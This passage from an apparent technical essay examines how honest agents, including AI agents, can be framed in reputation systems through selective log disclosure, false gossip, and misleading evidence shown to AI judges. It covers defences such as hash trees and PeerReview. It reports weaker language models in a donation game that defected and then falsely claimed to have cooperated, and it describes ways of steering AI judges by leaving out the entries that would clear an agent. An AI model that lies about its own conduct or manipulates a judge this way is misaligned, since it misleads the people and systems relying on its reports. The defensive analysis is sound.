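In simulations with 100 to 10,000 participants, honest participants kept higher average scores than malicious ones, even when nine in ten were malicious. When malicious participants behaved well for the first 90 per cent of a run, almost everyone ended with a perfect score. The simulated attackers misbehaved at random, and average scores can't show what would happen to a single agent they all targeted.

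The protocol also depends on its one witness, and A has no recourse if that witness colludes with M. Robie and Yoon leave designs with several witnesses to later work. Their analysis doesn't cover messages that M invents, although J can reject any that lack a valid signature from A. Sending everything through a witness roughly doubles delivery time.

### Gossip among language-model agents

AI agents can also judge each other by reports in ordinary language. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the recipient in a donation game told everyone what the donor had done, in one of five tones ranging from praise to criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

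| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The results show that gossip can make cooperation possible between agents that would otherwise refuse each other, and how much influence M could gain by lying.

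Agents sometimes criticised cooperators or praised defectors even when the experimenters had added no attackers, but cooperation stayed high for most models. In another version, donors could report on their own conduct. The stronger reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth, while some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their earnings in the long run.

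Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate false gossip using the two colluders, but average earnings don't show how often an honest agent lost help because of a lie, so the rate of false convictions is unknown.

The rules also limit what agents can check. No pair meets more than once, so a donor that hears that A is a cheat has no past dealings with A to compare with the rumour. It can only judge whether the accuser is reliable, for instance by considering whether the accuser has cheated it or lied about it. An attacker M that slanders only A and cheats nobody would give neither clue. Experimenters could test framing directly by adding such an attacker and comparing how often donors help A with and without the lies.

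Zhu and colleagues also replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the two signals. Even when the experimenters told them that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models cooperated less than they had with full messages. A registry that stores little more than a number may therefore give AI judges less useful information than gossip does, although a full message also lets M invent a convincing story.

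## Leaving out the context

If the true record already contains a refusal by A, M can frame A without inventing anything, by showing J the refusal and withholding the entries that explain it. Every signature J checks will be valid, and every statement J reads will be true.

### One log, four verdicts

Suppose A and M agree to clean a shared data set together. Their log has six entries, each signed by whoever wrote it.

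| Entry | Day | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A and M | Each will clean 1,000 records a week. If one misses a week, the other may suspend its share after two days' notice |
| 2 | 7 | A | A delivers 1,000 records |
| 3 | 8 | M | M tells A that it won't deliver its records |
| 4 | 9 | A | A gives notice that it will suspend its share on day 11 unless M delivers |
| 5 | 14 | M | M asks for A's next 1,000 records |
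| 6 | 14 | A | A refuses |

A kept the agreement by giving the required notice and withholding its share only after the notice period ended. M can get a different verdict by choosing what J sees.

| Entries J sees | Verdict on A | Verdict on M |
|---|---|---|
| All six | Kept the agreement | Broke it |
| Only 6 | Refused to deliver | None |
| All except 4 | Suspended work without notice | Broke the agreement |
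| All except 3 and 4 | Stopped work for no reason | None |

Leaving out only the notice is the subtlest of these attacks. M admits its own breach, which makes it look candid, and J still convicts A. The admission also hurts M's reputation, so the attack suits an M with an identity it can discard.

A can make the attack harder by including "under my notice of day 9" when it writes entry 6. M then can't show J the refusal without also showing that a notice may exist. J still has to see entry 4 to check the claim, but it now knows what to ask for. This takes A almost no effort, but it only protects entries that A writes itself. M could instead show J entries 1, 2 and 5 and truthfully add that the records never came.

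### Inclusion and completeness

M can prove that entry 6 really comes from the log without showing J the rest. The usual tool is a hash tree. A hash function *H* turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Let *h*₁ to *h*₆ be the fingerprints of the six entries. A computer combines them in pairs until only one is left:

```
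a = H(h1, h2)    b = H(h3, h4)    c = H(h5, h6)
d = H(a, b)
root = H(d, c)
```

Suppose A and M have both signed the root. To prove that entry 6 is in the log, M gives J the entry, *h*₅ and *d*. J computes *h*₆ from the entry, then *c* from *h*₅ and *h*₆, and finally *H*(*d*, *c*). If the result matches the signed root, this proof of inclusion shows that entry 6 is genuine.

J has learned nothing about the content of entry 4. That content affects *d*, but *d* looks like a random string whether the entry is a notice or an irrelevant message. If J knows the shape of the tree, it can tell that earlier entries exist but not whether any of them matters.

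A proof of completeness has to show that M left nothing out. M could give J all six entries, and J could rebuild the whole tree. If M dropped or altered entry 4, the result would not match the root. M could also prove that an interval is complete by giving J entries 3 to 6 and the fingerprint *a*, which are enough to rebuild the tree.

An interval proof helps only if M doesn't choose where the interval starts. M could give J entries 5 and 6 with *d* and truthfully say that nothing is missing between them. J therefore needs a fixed starting point, such as the signing of the agreement. Even then, the proof covers only what somebody logged. If A gave notice in a phone call, a complete log would still make A look guilty.

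### When scepticism forces disclosure

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued around 1980 that a sufficiently sceptical audience can make a selective speaker reveal everything. By their argument, J might not need such proofs. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the salesman knows which. He can prove the quality or stay silent, but he can't lie, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

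1. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5.
2. Salesmen with quality 3 or 4 would do better by proving it, so they speak up.
3. Buyers now know that silence means 1 or 2, and pay 1.5 for it.
4. The salesman with quality 2 therefore speaks up too.
5. Silence now means quality 1, so it conceals nothing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version for a salesman with any number of pieces of data. The salesman can always disclose everything, so whatever he reports must earn him at least as much as full disclosure would. If it ever earned him more, buyers would overestimate his products on average. But buyers who understand his strategy are right on average, so he never gains from hiding anything.

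M wants J to think badly of A, so a sceptical J would assume that anything M left out favours A. M could then convict A only by showing all six entries, and these clear A. J has to direct this scepticism at M, because M chose what to show. If J instead assumes that A is hiding whatever is missing, it helps M.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two: the audience knows that the speaker always has the information, and disclosure costs nothing. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect withholding, as if they could verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

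J often can't tell whether M has more to show. Milgrom suggested studying a speaker whose amount of data the audience can't verify, and economists usually credit the accounting scholar Ronald Dye with working this case out. Let *g* be the chance that A broke the norm, judging by entry 6 alone, and let *r* be the chance that M holds the whole log. An M that holds it shows it if it proves A's guilt and hides it otherwise. An M that doesn't hold it can show only entry 6. When J sees only entry 6, the chance that A is guilty is therefore

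*g*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *gr*)

Teaching notes from Northwestern University derive the price of a silent seller's product in the same way. If *g* is one half and M certainly holds the log, the chance of guilt is zero, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument implies. It rises to 9 per cent if *r* is 90 per cent and 33 per cent if *r* is one half. M can therefore make guilt seem more likely by claiming to have lost the log, or by passing entry 6 to B and letting B report it. B can truthfully say it has nothing else to show, and J may not realise that M chose the entry.

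A could supply the missing entry itself, but it may have kept no copy or promised M secrecy. If A would pay a $50 penalty for showing entry 4 and a good mark is worth $30 to it, A will stay silent even though it is innocent. J would also have to guess how much disclosure costs A. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for full disclosure when only the speaker knows this cost. It also finds that uncertainty about the cost can lead speakers to disclose unfavourable news, so a voluntary admission isn't always a sign of candour.

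J's limited attention causes a different problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. In equilibrium the salesman shows the *k* most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst of these. If M shows J the three worst of A's thousand entries, J could likewise assume that none of the other 997 is worse than the mildest of the three. But Milgrom assumes each piece of data is independent evidence of quality. The notice changes the meaning of the refusal, so J can't judge the two entries separately and add up the results.

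### Judges who announce their rules in advance

J might try to do better by announcing a strict policy, such as ignoring all partial logs. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) studied whether such announcements help. In their model, an agent who wants the highest possible reward chooses which verifiable evidence to show, and the person setting the reward wants it to fit the truth. They proved that, under natural conditions on the evidence, committing to a reward policy in advance gives the same outcome as deciding after seeing what the agent shows.

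The theorem concerns equilibria in which the agent tells the whole truth whenever hiding something would gain it nothing, and the person setting the reward takes unexpected disclosures at face value. It means that J can't extract more from M with a threat than with sensible scepticism about whatever M shows, but it doesn't guarantee that all the evidence comes out.

*Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that this equilibrium may not exist when the judge can only say yes or no. The paper's example is about approving aircraft designs, but the same numbers work for accusations. Suppose half of all accusations are sound, and in two thirds of the unsound ones, M holds a notice that clears A. J convicts only if the accusation is more than two thirds likely to be sound.

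If M always showed the notices it held, an accusation without a notice would be sound three times in four, and J would convict. But M would then gain by hiding the notices. If M always hid them, an accusation would be sound only half the time, and J would acquit. In every equilibrium, J acquits whenever M shows no notice. This protects A from being framed, but it also means real victims can never get a conviction.

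A completeness proof would help those victims. In Jiang's example, a dishonest accuser could imitate anything an honest one can show. With a signed root that covers the whole agreement, the honest accuser can show every entry and prove that no notice exists.

### The rule of completeness

American courts have a remedy for misleading selections in Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, known as the rule of completeness. When one party introduces all or part of a statement, the opponent can insist that the court immediately hear the rest of it, or another statement, if considering one without the other would be unfair (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*).

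The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) ordered an amendment to the rule in April 2023, and it took effect that December. The older version covered only written or recorded statements. The new version also covers unrecorded oral statements and statements made through conduct (John Marshall Law School, 2023). According to a report by the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), the rule is meant to deal with statements that a party introduces in a misleading way.

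The amendment also settled a disagreement among courts about whether a hearsay objection could keep out the completing part of a statement. Hearsay is roughly an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. If such an objection succeeded, one party could use half of a conversation and block the other half. The rule now lets the opponent complete the statement despite a hearsay objection.

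Under a similar rule, if M showed J the refusal, A could insist that J also see the notice. A wouldn't have to wait for its turn to speak, when J might have already made up its mind. But A couldn't use the rule to bring in 200 unrelated good deeds, because fairness doesn't require J to consider those alongside the refusal. A would also need some proof that it gave notice. Antrim points out that a party seeking completion must still provide admissible evidence about the missing statement.

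Rule 106 works because the opponent is in the courtroom and knows what the other side has introduced. But M can show entry 6 to a hundred possible clients without A finding out, so a reputation system that copied the rule would also have to notify A of each accusation.

### AI judges and missing entries

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how AI judges' verdicts change when the entries that would clear an agent are removed from its log. Studies of other kinds of records suggest that AI judges are poor at noticing what is missing.

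*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on summaries of medical consultations. Each judge scored a correct note and a copy with one error. A judge that guessed would score the flawed copy lower half the time. The eight judge designs scored it lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact was missing. These judges could compare the note with a transcript of the consultation, whereas J usually has no such record to compare with M's selection.

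Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one helped, while rewording the instructions and combining several votes did little. A single prompt that used this method caught 36.9 per cent of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of complete ones. The best ordinary design with a similar rate of false alarms caught only 8.3 per cent. J could instead make its list from the norm, asking whether there was an agreement, whether M had performed its part and whether A had given notice. The list would show J which entry to ask for, although nobody has tested this on records of conduct.

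An incomplete official record can be worse than none. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave the judges both documents but removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other. In some runs, the judges also got a line from an official-looking register, but the researchers had deleted half the replacements from it. The table shows how many of the 24 errors affected by these deletions each judge caught.

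| Judge | From the documents alone | With the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Warning the judges that the register might be incomplete restored most of the lost catches for all except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms about documents that were still in force. If AI judges treat logs of conduct the same way, J might overlook a notice in A's emails because the official log doesn't contain one. A warning might make J look again, but could also make it doubt complete logs.

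Even a judge that has the context may not use it. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) asked two language models to assign reputations in a cooperation game. Both disapproved of defections in almost all circumstances, even though they knew everyone's reputations. They became more willing to approve of punishing a bad player when told that defection can sometimes be acceptable. A's notice may therefore help little unless J's instructions also state that the norm permits a refusal after notice. Pires and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally rely more on the recipient's reputation when judging a refusal. Such models are fairer to A when they see the whole log, but M also has more to gain by hiding part of it.

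AI judges can also see evidence on both sides and then ignore one side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges who gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence had usually just listed items for both sides. Restoring entry 4 may therefore not be enough to change the verdict.

Tests of this on agents' logs will need to allow for verdicts that change for no good reason. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), removing one sentence from stories about personal conflicts changed 7.9 per cent of verdicts. In one example, the missing sentence gave only the narrator's age, height and weight. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as a remark about the weather, changed 8.1 per cent. If removing A's notice changed 10 per cent of verdicts, most of those changes could be noise.

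Relevant context can have a larger effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) varied the consequences, emotions and relationships in moral dilemmas, and most of the resulting shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action. The models were choosing their own actions, so the figures may not apply to a model judging A.

### Remedies and their costs

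Letting A add entries is the remedy closest to Rule 106. It is good for privacy, because A reveals only what it needs for its defence, but it slows J down, because J has to notify A and wait for an answer. J must then reconsider the verdict, whereas in the ERC-8004 registry A's reply leaves A's score unchanged.

This remedy has some theoretical support even when J is naive. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) models two litigants who pay to produce evidence for a jury that mistakes their selections for a random sample. If both produce evidence, the jury reaches the decision it would have made with full information. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosure is costly, each party may reveal less because another can speak, and the audience can end up worse informed. A right to reply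 works best if replying is easy and J still expects M to show the relevant entries.

J could instead require M to disclose everything from the start of the agreement to the disputed act. This protects A even if it has lost its copy or never hears about the accusation. The record needn't take up much space. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, estimates that a shared log of signed events would grow by about 26 kilobytes per participant a year, or 2.6 gigabytes for 100,000 participants. His estimate is for scientists, and busy AI agents would produce much more. J also has to read the entries, which may take more resources than storing them.

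Disclosing whole intervals exposes prices, customers and other details unrelated to the dispute. A separate hash tree for each agreement would at least avoid exposing A's other clients. M could also replace a confidential entry with its fingerprint, which still lets J rebuild the root. J would see exactly where the gap is, but M could use confidentiality as an excuse to hide the notice. The system could prevent this by storing a short label with each entry, such as "notice" or "delivery", that no one is allowed to hide.

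Drawing an adverse inference means assuming that a missing entry would have hurt whoever failed to produce it. This requires no extra disclosure and takes J almost no effort, but J has to know who could have filled the gap. If M had entry 4 and was free to show it, J should assume that it favours A. J shouldn't infer from A's silence that the entry hurts A unless A also had a copy and could safely show it. A secrecy clause that allows disclosure to J in a dispute would make A's silence easier to interpret. Adverse inference also gives dishonest agents a reason to create gaps and blame them on others, so J needs to know who was responsible for keeping each entry.

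The strictest remedy is to decide nothing until J has the full log. M could then gain nothing by selecting entries, but a real defector could block every verdict against it by withholding a single entry. In the design Prost simulated, critics stake some of their reputation on a criticism and get it back when later evidence supports them, but that evidence is seldom available, so the system rarely settles criticism. An honest victim with an incomplete log might be stuck in the same way, because J could not rule on its complaint. Prost also warns that when every assessment is signed and permanent, people may stop making negative ones for fear of retaliation.

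Demanding the full log also exposes the most private information. A and M could limit this by letting a neutral auditor read everything and tell J only whether A gave notice before refusing. J would then have to trust the auditor, whom M could try to deceive or bribe.

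## How accountable systems protect correct participants

M gains little by bribing an auditor if J can repeat the audit. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built PeerReview on this principle, for networks whose computers belong to different owners. Each computer, or node, keeps a signed log of the messages it sends and receives, and other nodes replay the log to check that it followed its protocol. Haeberlen et al. point out that a coalition can denounce an honest participant in EigenTrust. A denunciation has no effect in PeerReview without evidence that every node can check for itself.

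### Accuracy and completeness

Haeberlen and colleagues explain their definitions with a toy protocol in which nodes lend each other a resource such as storage space. Each node has 10 units to lend. A client asks a server for *k* units by sending REQUEST *k*. If the server has at least *k* units free, it must answer GRANT *k*, and otherwise it keeps the request until it has enough. The client sends RELEASE *k* when it has finished with them.

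A correct node follows the protocol exactly, and any other node is faulty. For example, a server that grants 8 units when it has only 5 free is faulty because it sent a message no correct node would have sent. A server that acts as if it never received a request is also faulty, because it ignored a message it should have accepted.

Ideally, every correct node would expose every faulty one, and no correct node would ever expose another correct node. The first goal is impossible because nodes can judge each other only by messages. They can't detect a fault that affects no messages, such as an overheating processor, or check reports about the outside world, such as a faulty weather station's report of a gale when there is only a light breeze. Faulty nodes can also hide what they have told each other, and an answer that seems to be missing may only be late.

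PeerReview therefore has two grades of accusation. Let J stand for any correct node. J exposes a node when it holds a proof that the node broke the protocol. J suspects a node when, as far as J knows, the node hasn't answered a particular message or request, and J withdraws the suspicion once the answer arrives. Accuracy consists of two promises about these verdicts:

1. No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
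2. No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

Completeness consists of two more:

1. If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it forever.
2. If a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, even through a chain of other messages, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects either that node or a faulty accomplice. (An accomplice is a node that the faulty message influenced on its way to the correct one.)

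The guarantee that a correct node is never exposed holds at all times and does not depend on chance. Completeness is weaker, because detection may take a long time and may catch only the accomplice, and some faults are never detected. For example, if a client breaks the toy protocol by asking B for more units before releasing the ones it has, nobody can expose the client as long as B doesn't report it and B's messages to everyone else are correct. Haeberlen and colleagues consider such faults unimportant in practice, because the correct nodes see only good behaviour.

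The design rests on six assumptions:

1. The software under audit is deterministic, which means that the same starting state and the same inputs always produce the same outputs.
2. A message from one correct node to another eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough.
3. Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, or work back from a hash to an input that produces it.
4. Each node has a signing key tied to a unique identity, and faulty nodes can't forge a correct node's signature.
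5. Every node has a reference copy of the software that each other node should be running, and can start that copy from a saved state.
6. Certain other nodes, called witnesses, audit each node, and the group made up of the node and its witnesses includes at least one correct node.

### From a signed log to a verdict

Suppose A lends units to B and then to M. A's log contains every column of this table except the last, which an auditor works out.

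| Entry | Type | Content | Units A has free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received | REQUEST 5 from B | 10 |
| 2 | Sent | GRANT 5 to B | 5 |
| 3 | Received | RELEASE 5 from B | 10 |
| 4 | Received | REQUEST 8 from M | 10 |
| 5 | Sent | GRANT 8 to M | 2 |

Entry *k* has a sequence number *sₖ*, a type *tₖ* and content *cₖ*. A also computes a hash for each entry:

*hₖ* = *H*(*hₖ₋₁* ‖ *sₖ* ‖ *tₖ* ‖ *H*(*cₖ*))

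The sign ‖ means joining items end to end, and the chain starts from a value everyone knows. Each hash depends on the previous one, so *h*₅ depends on all five entries. A's signature on the pair (5, *h*₅), called an authenticator, commits A to entry 5 and everything before it. If A later produces a log that doesn't lead to *h*₅, anyone who holds the authenticator can prove that A tampered with the log.

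PeerReview uses these logs in five procedures. The first, the commitment protocol, covers sending and receiving messages. Before A sends GRANT 8 to M, it logs the message. It then attaches *h*₄, the number 5 and its signature on 5 and *h*₅. M recomputes *h*₅, checks the signature and discards the message if the check fails. Otherwise M logs the message as received and returns an acknowledgement with its own authenticator. Each side now holds the other's signature on a log that contains the message. An entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator, so nobody can log a message they never received.

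A faulty server could try to keep two logs, one showing 5 units lent to B and the other 8 lent to M. Each would look correct alone. To detect this, the consistency protocol has nodes forward the authenticators they receive from a server to that server's witnesses. Each witness takes the ones with the lowest and highest numbers and asks the server for all the log entries between them. A server with a single log can supply a chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators, but a server with two logs can't, and its signatures prove the fork. The witnesses also look through the log for authenticators from other nodes and send these to those nodes' witnesses, in case the server was hiding them for an accomplice.

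In the audit protocol, each witness regularly fetches the new entries and replays them. It loads a saved state into its reference copy of the software, feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with the logged ones. At entry 5, the copy has 10 units free and a request for 8, so it grants 8, as A did. Because the witness checks against the reference copy, nobody has to write a formal description of correct behaviour.

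The challenge protocol deals with nodes that don't answer. In an audit challenge, the challenger presents two authenticators and demands the log entries between them. In a send challenge, the challenger presents a message and demands an acknowledgement. The challenger gives either kind of challenge to the node's witnesses, which pass it on to the node and suspect the node until it answers. In the evidence transfer protocol, nodes regularly collect challenges and proofs from the witnesses of the nodes they deal with, and check them themselves.

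### Five attempts to frame A

M could start by falsely telling J that A sent GRANT 8 while B still held 5 units, which would have been a breach. The commitment protocol stops this because M would need A's authenticator for that message and can't forge one. If M writes the invented grant into its own log anyway, the entry will lack a matching authenticator, and an audit will incriminate M.

M could also deny that the real grant arrived and complain that A ignored its request. If M acknowledged the grant, A holds M's signature on a log that contains it, which contradicts M's denial. If M didn't acknowledge it, A sends the grant to M's witnesses as a challenge, and correct nodes suspect M until it accepts the grant. This avoids the deadlock in the CLARINET example, where an auditor had two conflicting logs and couldn't tell who had lied. J doesn't need to decide whether M lost the grant or is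 lying, because M can clear itself by accepting it now.

Suppose M is one of A's witnesses and has a copy of A's log. M could change entry 2 from GRANT 5 to GRANT 9, which B hadn't asked for. The new content has a different hash, so every later hash changes too, and none of them matches an authenticator from A. To make the altered log convincing, M would have to forge A's signature.

Deleting entry 3 would be subtler, because A would then seem to have lent 13 units out of 10. This is like hiding A's notice in the dispute about the data set, and the hash chain defeats it the same way it defeats the alteration. Starting the log at entry 4 doesn't help M either. A replay has to begin from a saved state that matches the log, so M can't pretend that A had only 5 units free at that point.

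M's last option is to claim that A never responded to a request. Suppose a second identity of M's asks A for 3 units. A has only 2 free, so it acknowledges the request and keeps it waiting. M then files a challenge. A sends the acknowledgement again, and J withdraws its suspicion. If the request really had been lost, A could acknowledge it now, and J would still withdraw its suspicion. The replay also shows that A was right not to grant the units. J often couldn't check such an excuse in the donation game, but it can here because A's log records every loan and return.

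### When every witness is faulty

Suppose M controls all of A's witnesses. They can refuse to audit A, spread rumours and send J fabricated logs. J applies the same rules to all evidence, whoever sent it, and discards whatever fails. In an appendix to the technical report on PeerReview, Haeberlen and colleagues list the only two kinds of proof that count:

- An authenticator and a log segment, both signed by A, that give different hashes for the same sequence number.
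- A log segment signed by A that starts from a matching saved state and fails the replay.

If A is correct, the first kind of proof can't exist, because a correct node never uses a sequence number twice. The second can't exist either, because A has logged its inputs and outputs faithfully and its software is deterministic, so a replay gives the same outputs. No valid proof against A therefore exists, no matter how many witnesses M has.

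A similar argument shows that a correct A cannot remain under suspicion permanently. A valid audit challenge needs two authenticators that A signed, so A has the entries between them and can supply them. A valid send challenge contains a message for A, which A has either already acknowledged or can acknowledge now. The witnesses could withhold A's answer, but J also sends the challenge directly to A, and under the second assumption A's reply eventually arrives.

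Neither argument needs an honest witness. The assumption that A or one of its witnesses is correct matters only for completeness. If a faulty node's witnesses are all faulty too, they can ignore its breaches, and nobody else may ever obtain the proof. Haeberlen and colleagues confirm that having too few witnesses can make PeerReview miss faults but can't make it convict correct nodes. J won't expose A even if A and J are the only correct nodes in the network, whereas a median rating fails when a majority of raters lie.

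M can still get A suspected temporarily. A node that collects a new challenge against A suspects A until it gets the answer, so M could renew the suspicion by filing more challenges. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledged in their 2006 proposal for PeerReview that a correct node can move from trusted to suspected and back, for instance because of long message delays. PeerReview also sets no deadline for messages to arrive. If M blocks A's connection for a day, J may suspect A all day without violating accuracy. In the video-streaming system that Haeberlen and colleagues built to test PeerReview, A could stop receiving video, because clients forward video to each other and stop supplying any client they suspect.

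The streaming tests give some evidence that real defectors don't benefit from having suspicion withdrawn so readily. One client forwarded video only when its witnesses challenged it. It still received most of the video in time, but it had to send more data than a cooperative client. Another client never forwarded anything, and the other nodes exposed it and stopped sending it video. None of the tests included a node that made false accusations, so the argument for accuracy depends on the proofs.

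### What accuracy still depends on

Above all, A has to keep its signing key secret. If M steals the key, it can sign a different entry 5 with a new hash. J then has two signed versions of the same entry, which is a valid proof that A kept two logs.

This false conviction would be permanent. In the 2006 proposal, nodes could discard old evidence along with old logs, for instance after a month, so an exposed node would eventually return. The 2007 system also lets nodes delete old log entries, but a proof stays valid without them, and an exposed node stays exposed forever. This is sensible for real defectors, who could otherwise just wait to return, but an honest agent whose key was stolen would have been better off under the older rule.

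An honest operator could also cause a fork by accident. Suppose A's computer crashes after entry 5, and its owner restores a backup that ends at entry 3. A then signs a new entry 4. M still has A's authenticator for the old entry 5 and can use it to demand entries that A no longer has. If A later signs another entry 5, M can prove a fork. By the formal definition A is faulty, so the theorem still holds, but A's owner cheated nobody. If M caused the crash, this is a way of framing A that PeerReview doesn't prevent. A's owner can guard against it by safely storing each log entry in more than one place before A signs it.

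The software also has to be deterministic. Linux's file system chose where to store data partly at random, so Haeberlen and colleagues had to write a 467-line patch for the operating system. They also made file servers handle conflicting requests one at a time, because the result of a read can depend on whether it finishes before or after a write. Programs that need random numbers can save the seed (starting value) of their random-number generator, though an auditor can then predict their later choices.

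Mistakes in this work can cause honest nodes to be exposed as faulty. PeerReview revealed several timing bugs in ePOST, a peer-to-peer email system, because they appeared in either the original run or the replay, but not both. ePOST's developers confirmed the bugs, and Haeberlen and colleagues count such discoveries as an extra benefit. In live use, however, any of these bugs could have produced proof of misbehavior against someone running the official software.

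AI agents are harder to check by replay because language models usually generate text partly at random. One solution is to log the model's replies as inputs to the agent's other software. A replay can then check what that software did with each reply, but not whether the model should have produced it.

J also needs the right reference software. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that a node can use its own software to check others that follow the same protocol, and note that this reveals differences between implementations in unusual cases. M could exploit this by finding an input that A's and J's programs handle differently and sending it to A. A would then fail its next audit, even though both programs were written in good faith. J could prevent this by using a signed copy of the software from a source that everyone trusts, or by replaying A's log with the exact version that A is supposed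 to run.

The hash function matters because M writes some of the messages in A's log. If M could find two requests with the same hash, it could send A one of them and later show J the other, making A's answer look wrong. The 2007 prototype used SHA-1. Researchers have since found such pairs for SHA-1, so a new system would need a stronger hash function.

Even when all of this works, accuracy covers only breaches of the written protocol, but people often want to judge behaviour by other standards too.

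### The cost of catching every fault

Detecting faults takes fewer machines than hiding their effects from users. A conventional system needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines to keep giving correct answers when *f* of them are faulty. Detection needs only *f* + 1, because one correct machine is enough to find the evidence. But detection happens after the fault, so it can't prevent permanent damage such as the deletion of every copy of a file.

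The number of witnesses largely determines the overhead. If a fraction *ϕ* of *N* nodes may be faulty, each node needs *ψ* = ⌈*ϕN*⌉ witnesses (rounded up) to ensure that every faulty node has a correct witness. In the consistency protocol, each of the receiver's witnesses may send an authenticator to each of the sender's witnesses, so the traffic per node grows with *ψ*², and therefore with *N*².

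Accepting a small risk of missed faults makes this much cheaper. If the witnesses are a random selection, all *ψ* witnesses of a given node are faulty with probability *ϕ*^*ψ*. The probability that this happens to at least one of the *N* nodes should be no more than a chosen limit *P*:

1 − (1 − *ϕ*^*ψ*)^*N* ≤ *P*

Solving for the number of witnesses gives

*ψ* = ⌈ln(1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*)) / ln *ϕ*⌉

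With 1,000 nodes, one tenth of them faulty, and a limit of one in a million, (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*) is about 1 − 10⁻⁹, so the formula gives ln(10⁻⁹)/ln(0.1) = −20.72/−2.303 = 9 witnesses per node. The chance that all nine witnesses of a given node are faulty is one in a billion, so the chance that this happens to any of the 1,000 nodes is about one in a million.

| Nodes | Witnesses per node, to catch every detectable fault | Witnesses per node, with a one-in-a-million risk |
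|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 11 |

The number of witnesses now grows with the logarithm of *N*. The witnesses can save more by forwarding each authenticator only with some probability *ξ*. If the system may miss a given fault with probability *Q*, the smallest value that works is

*ξ* = (1 − *Q*^(1/*ψ*²)) / (1 − *ϕ*)²

This version follows from the derivation in the technical report. The conference paper prints 1 − *Q* in place of *Q*, which would make *ξ* far too small. With nine witnesses and *Q* also at one in a million, *ξ* is about 19 per cent. Each authenticator then takes about 16 transmissions instead of 81, and never more than about 17, however many witnesses there are. With both savings, the total traffic per node grows only with the logarithm of *N*, provided each node sends the same number of messages as before.

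These savings increase the risk of a missed defection but not of a false conviction. They also require that M can't influence who its witnesses are. In the email system, a node's witnesses are the nodes whose identifiers are closest to its own, so nodes mustn't choose their own identifiers. If M could surround itself with false identities, it would escape detection. M could also surround A with them, but it still couldn't produce a proof against A.

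Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead in three applications:

| Application | Witnesses per node | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network file servers | 2 | Throughput fell to about a third |
| Peer-to-peer email (ePOST) | 5 | Traffic per node rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits a second; the log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour |
| Video streaming | 2 | The log grew by 147 megabytes an hour, of which 135 were video that a node could soon delete |

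The file servers lost throughput because each one also replayed the requests of two others. When requests came in short bursts, the servers could postpone the audits and work at almost full speed. An empty request took 0.08 milliseconds without PeerReview and 1.6 milliseconds with it, almost entirely because of the signatures. This delay matters inside a data centre but would hardly be noticeable over the internet.

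Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that ordinary broadband connections of the time could support an email system of about 130 nodes if PeerReview had to catch every detectable fault, and more than 10,000 nodes with the two savings. The figures come from replaying one day of messages among 25 users, so the larger numbers are extrapolations.

Auditing also reduces privacy, because any node may ask for A's log. Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving software that handles secret keys or private text out of the audit. The email system encrypts messages outside the audited part, so witnesses can check whether a node delivered a message but can't read it. But J can't use the log to settle accusations about what A did in the unaudited parts.

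### Later systems and trusted hardware

In 2010, Haeberlen and three co-authors presented accountable virtual machines, which apply PeerReview's idea to a whole simulated computer. The virtual machine logs all its inputs, so an auditor can replay software that was not designed for auditing.

Other researchers have used trusted hardware to prevent forked logs, which would make much of the consistency protocol unnecessary. An early example, attested append-only memory, appeared at the same conference as PeerReview. It keeps a log in the hardware and gives each entry a higher number than the last, so a node can't present two versions of the same entry.

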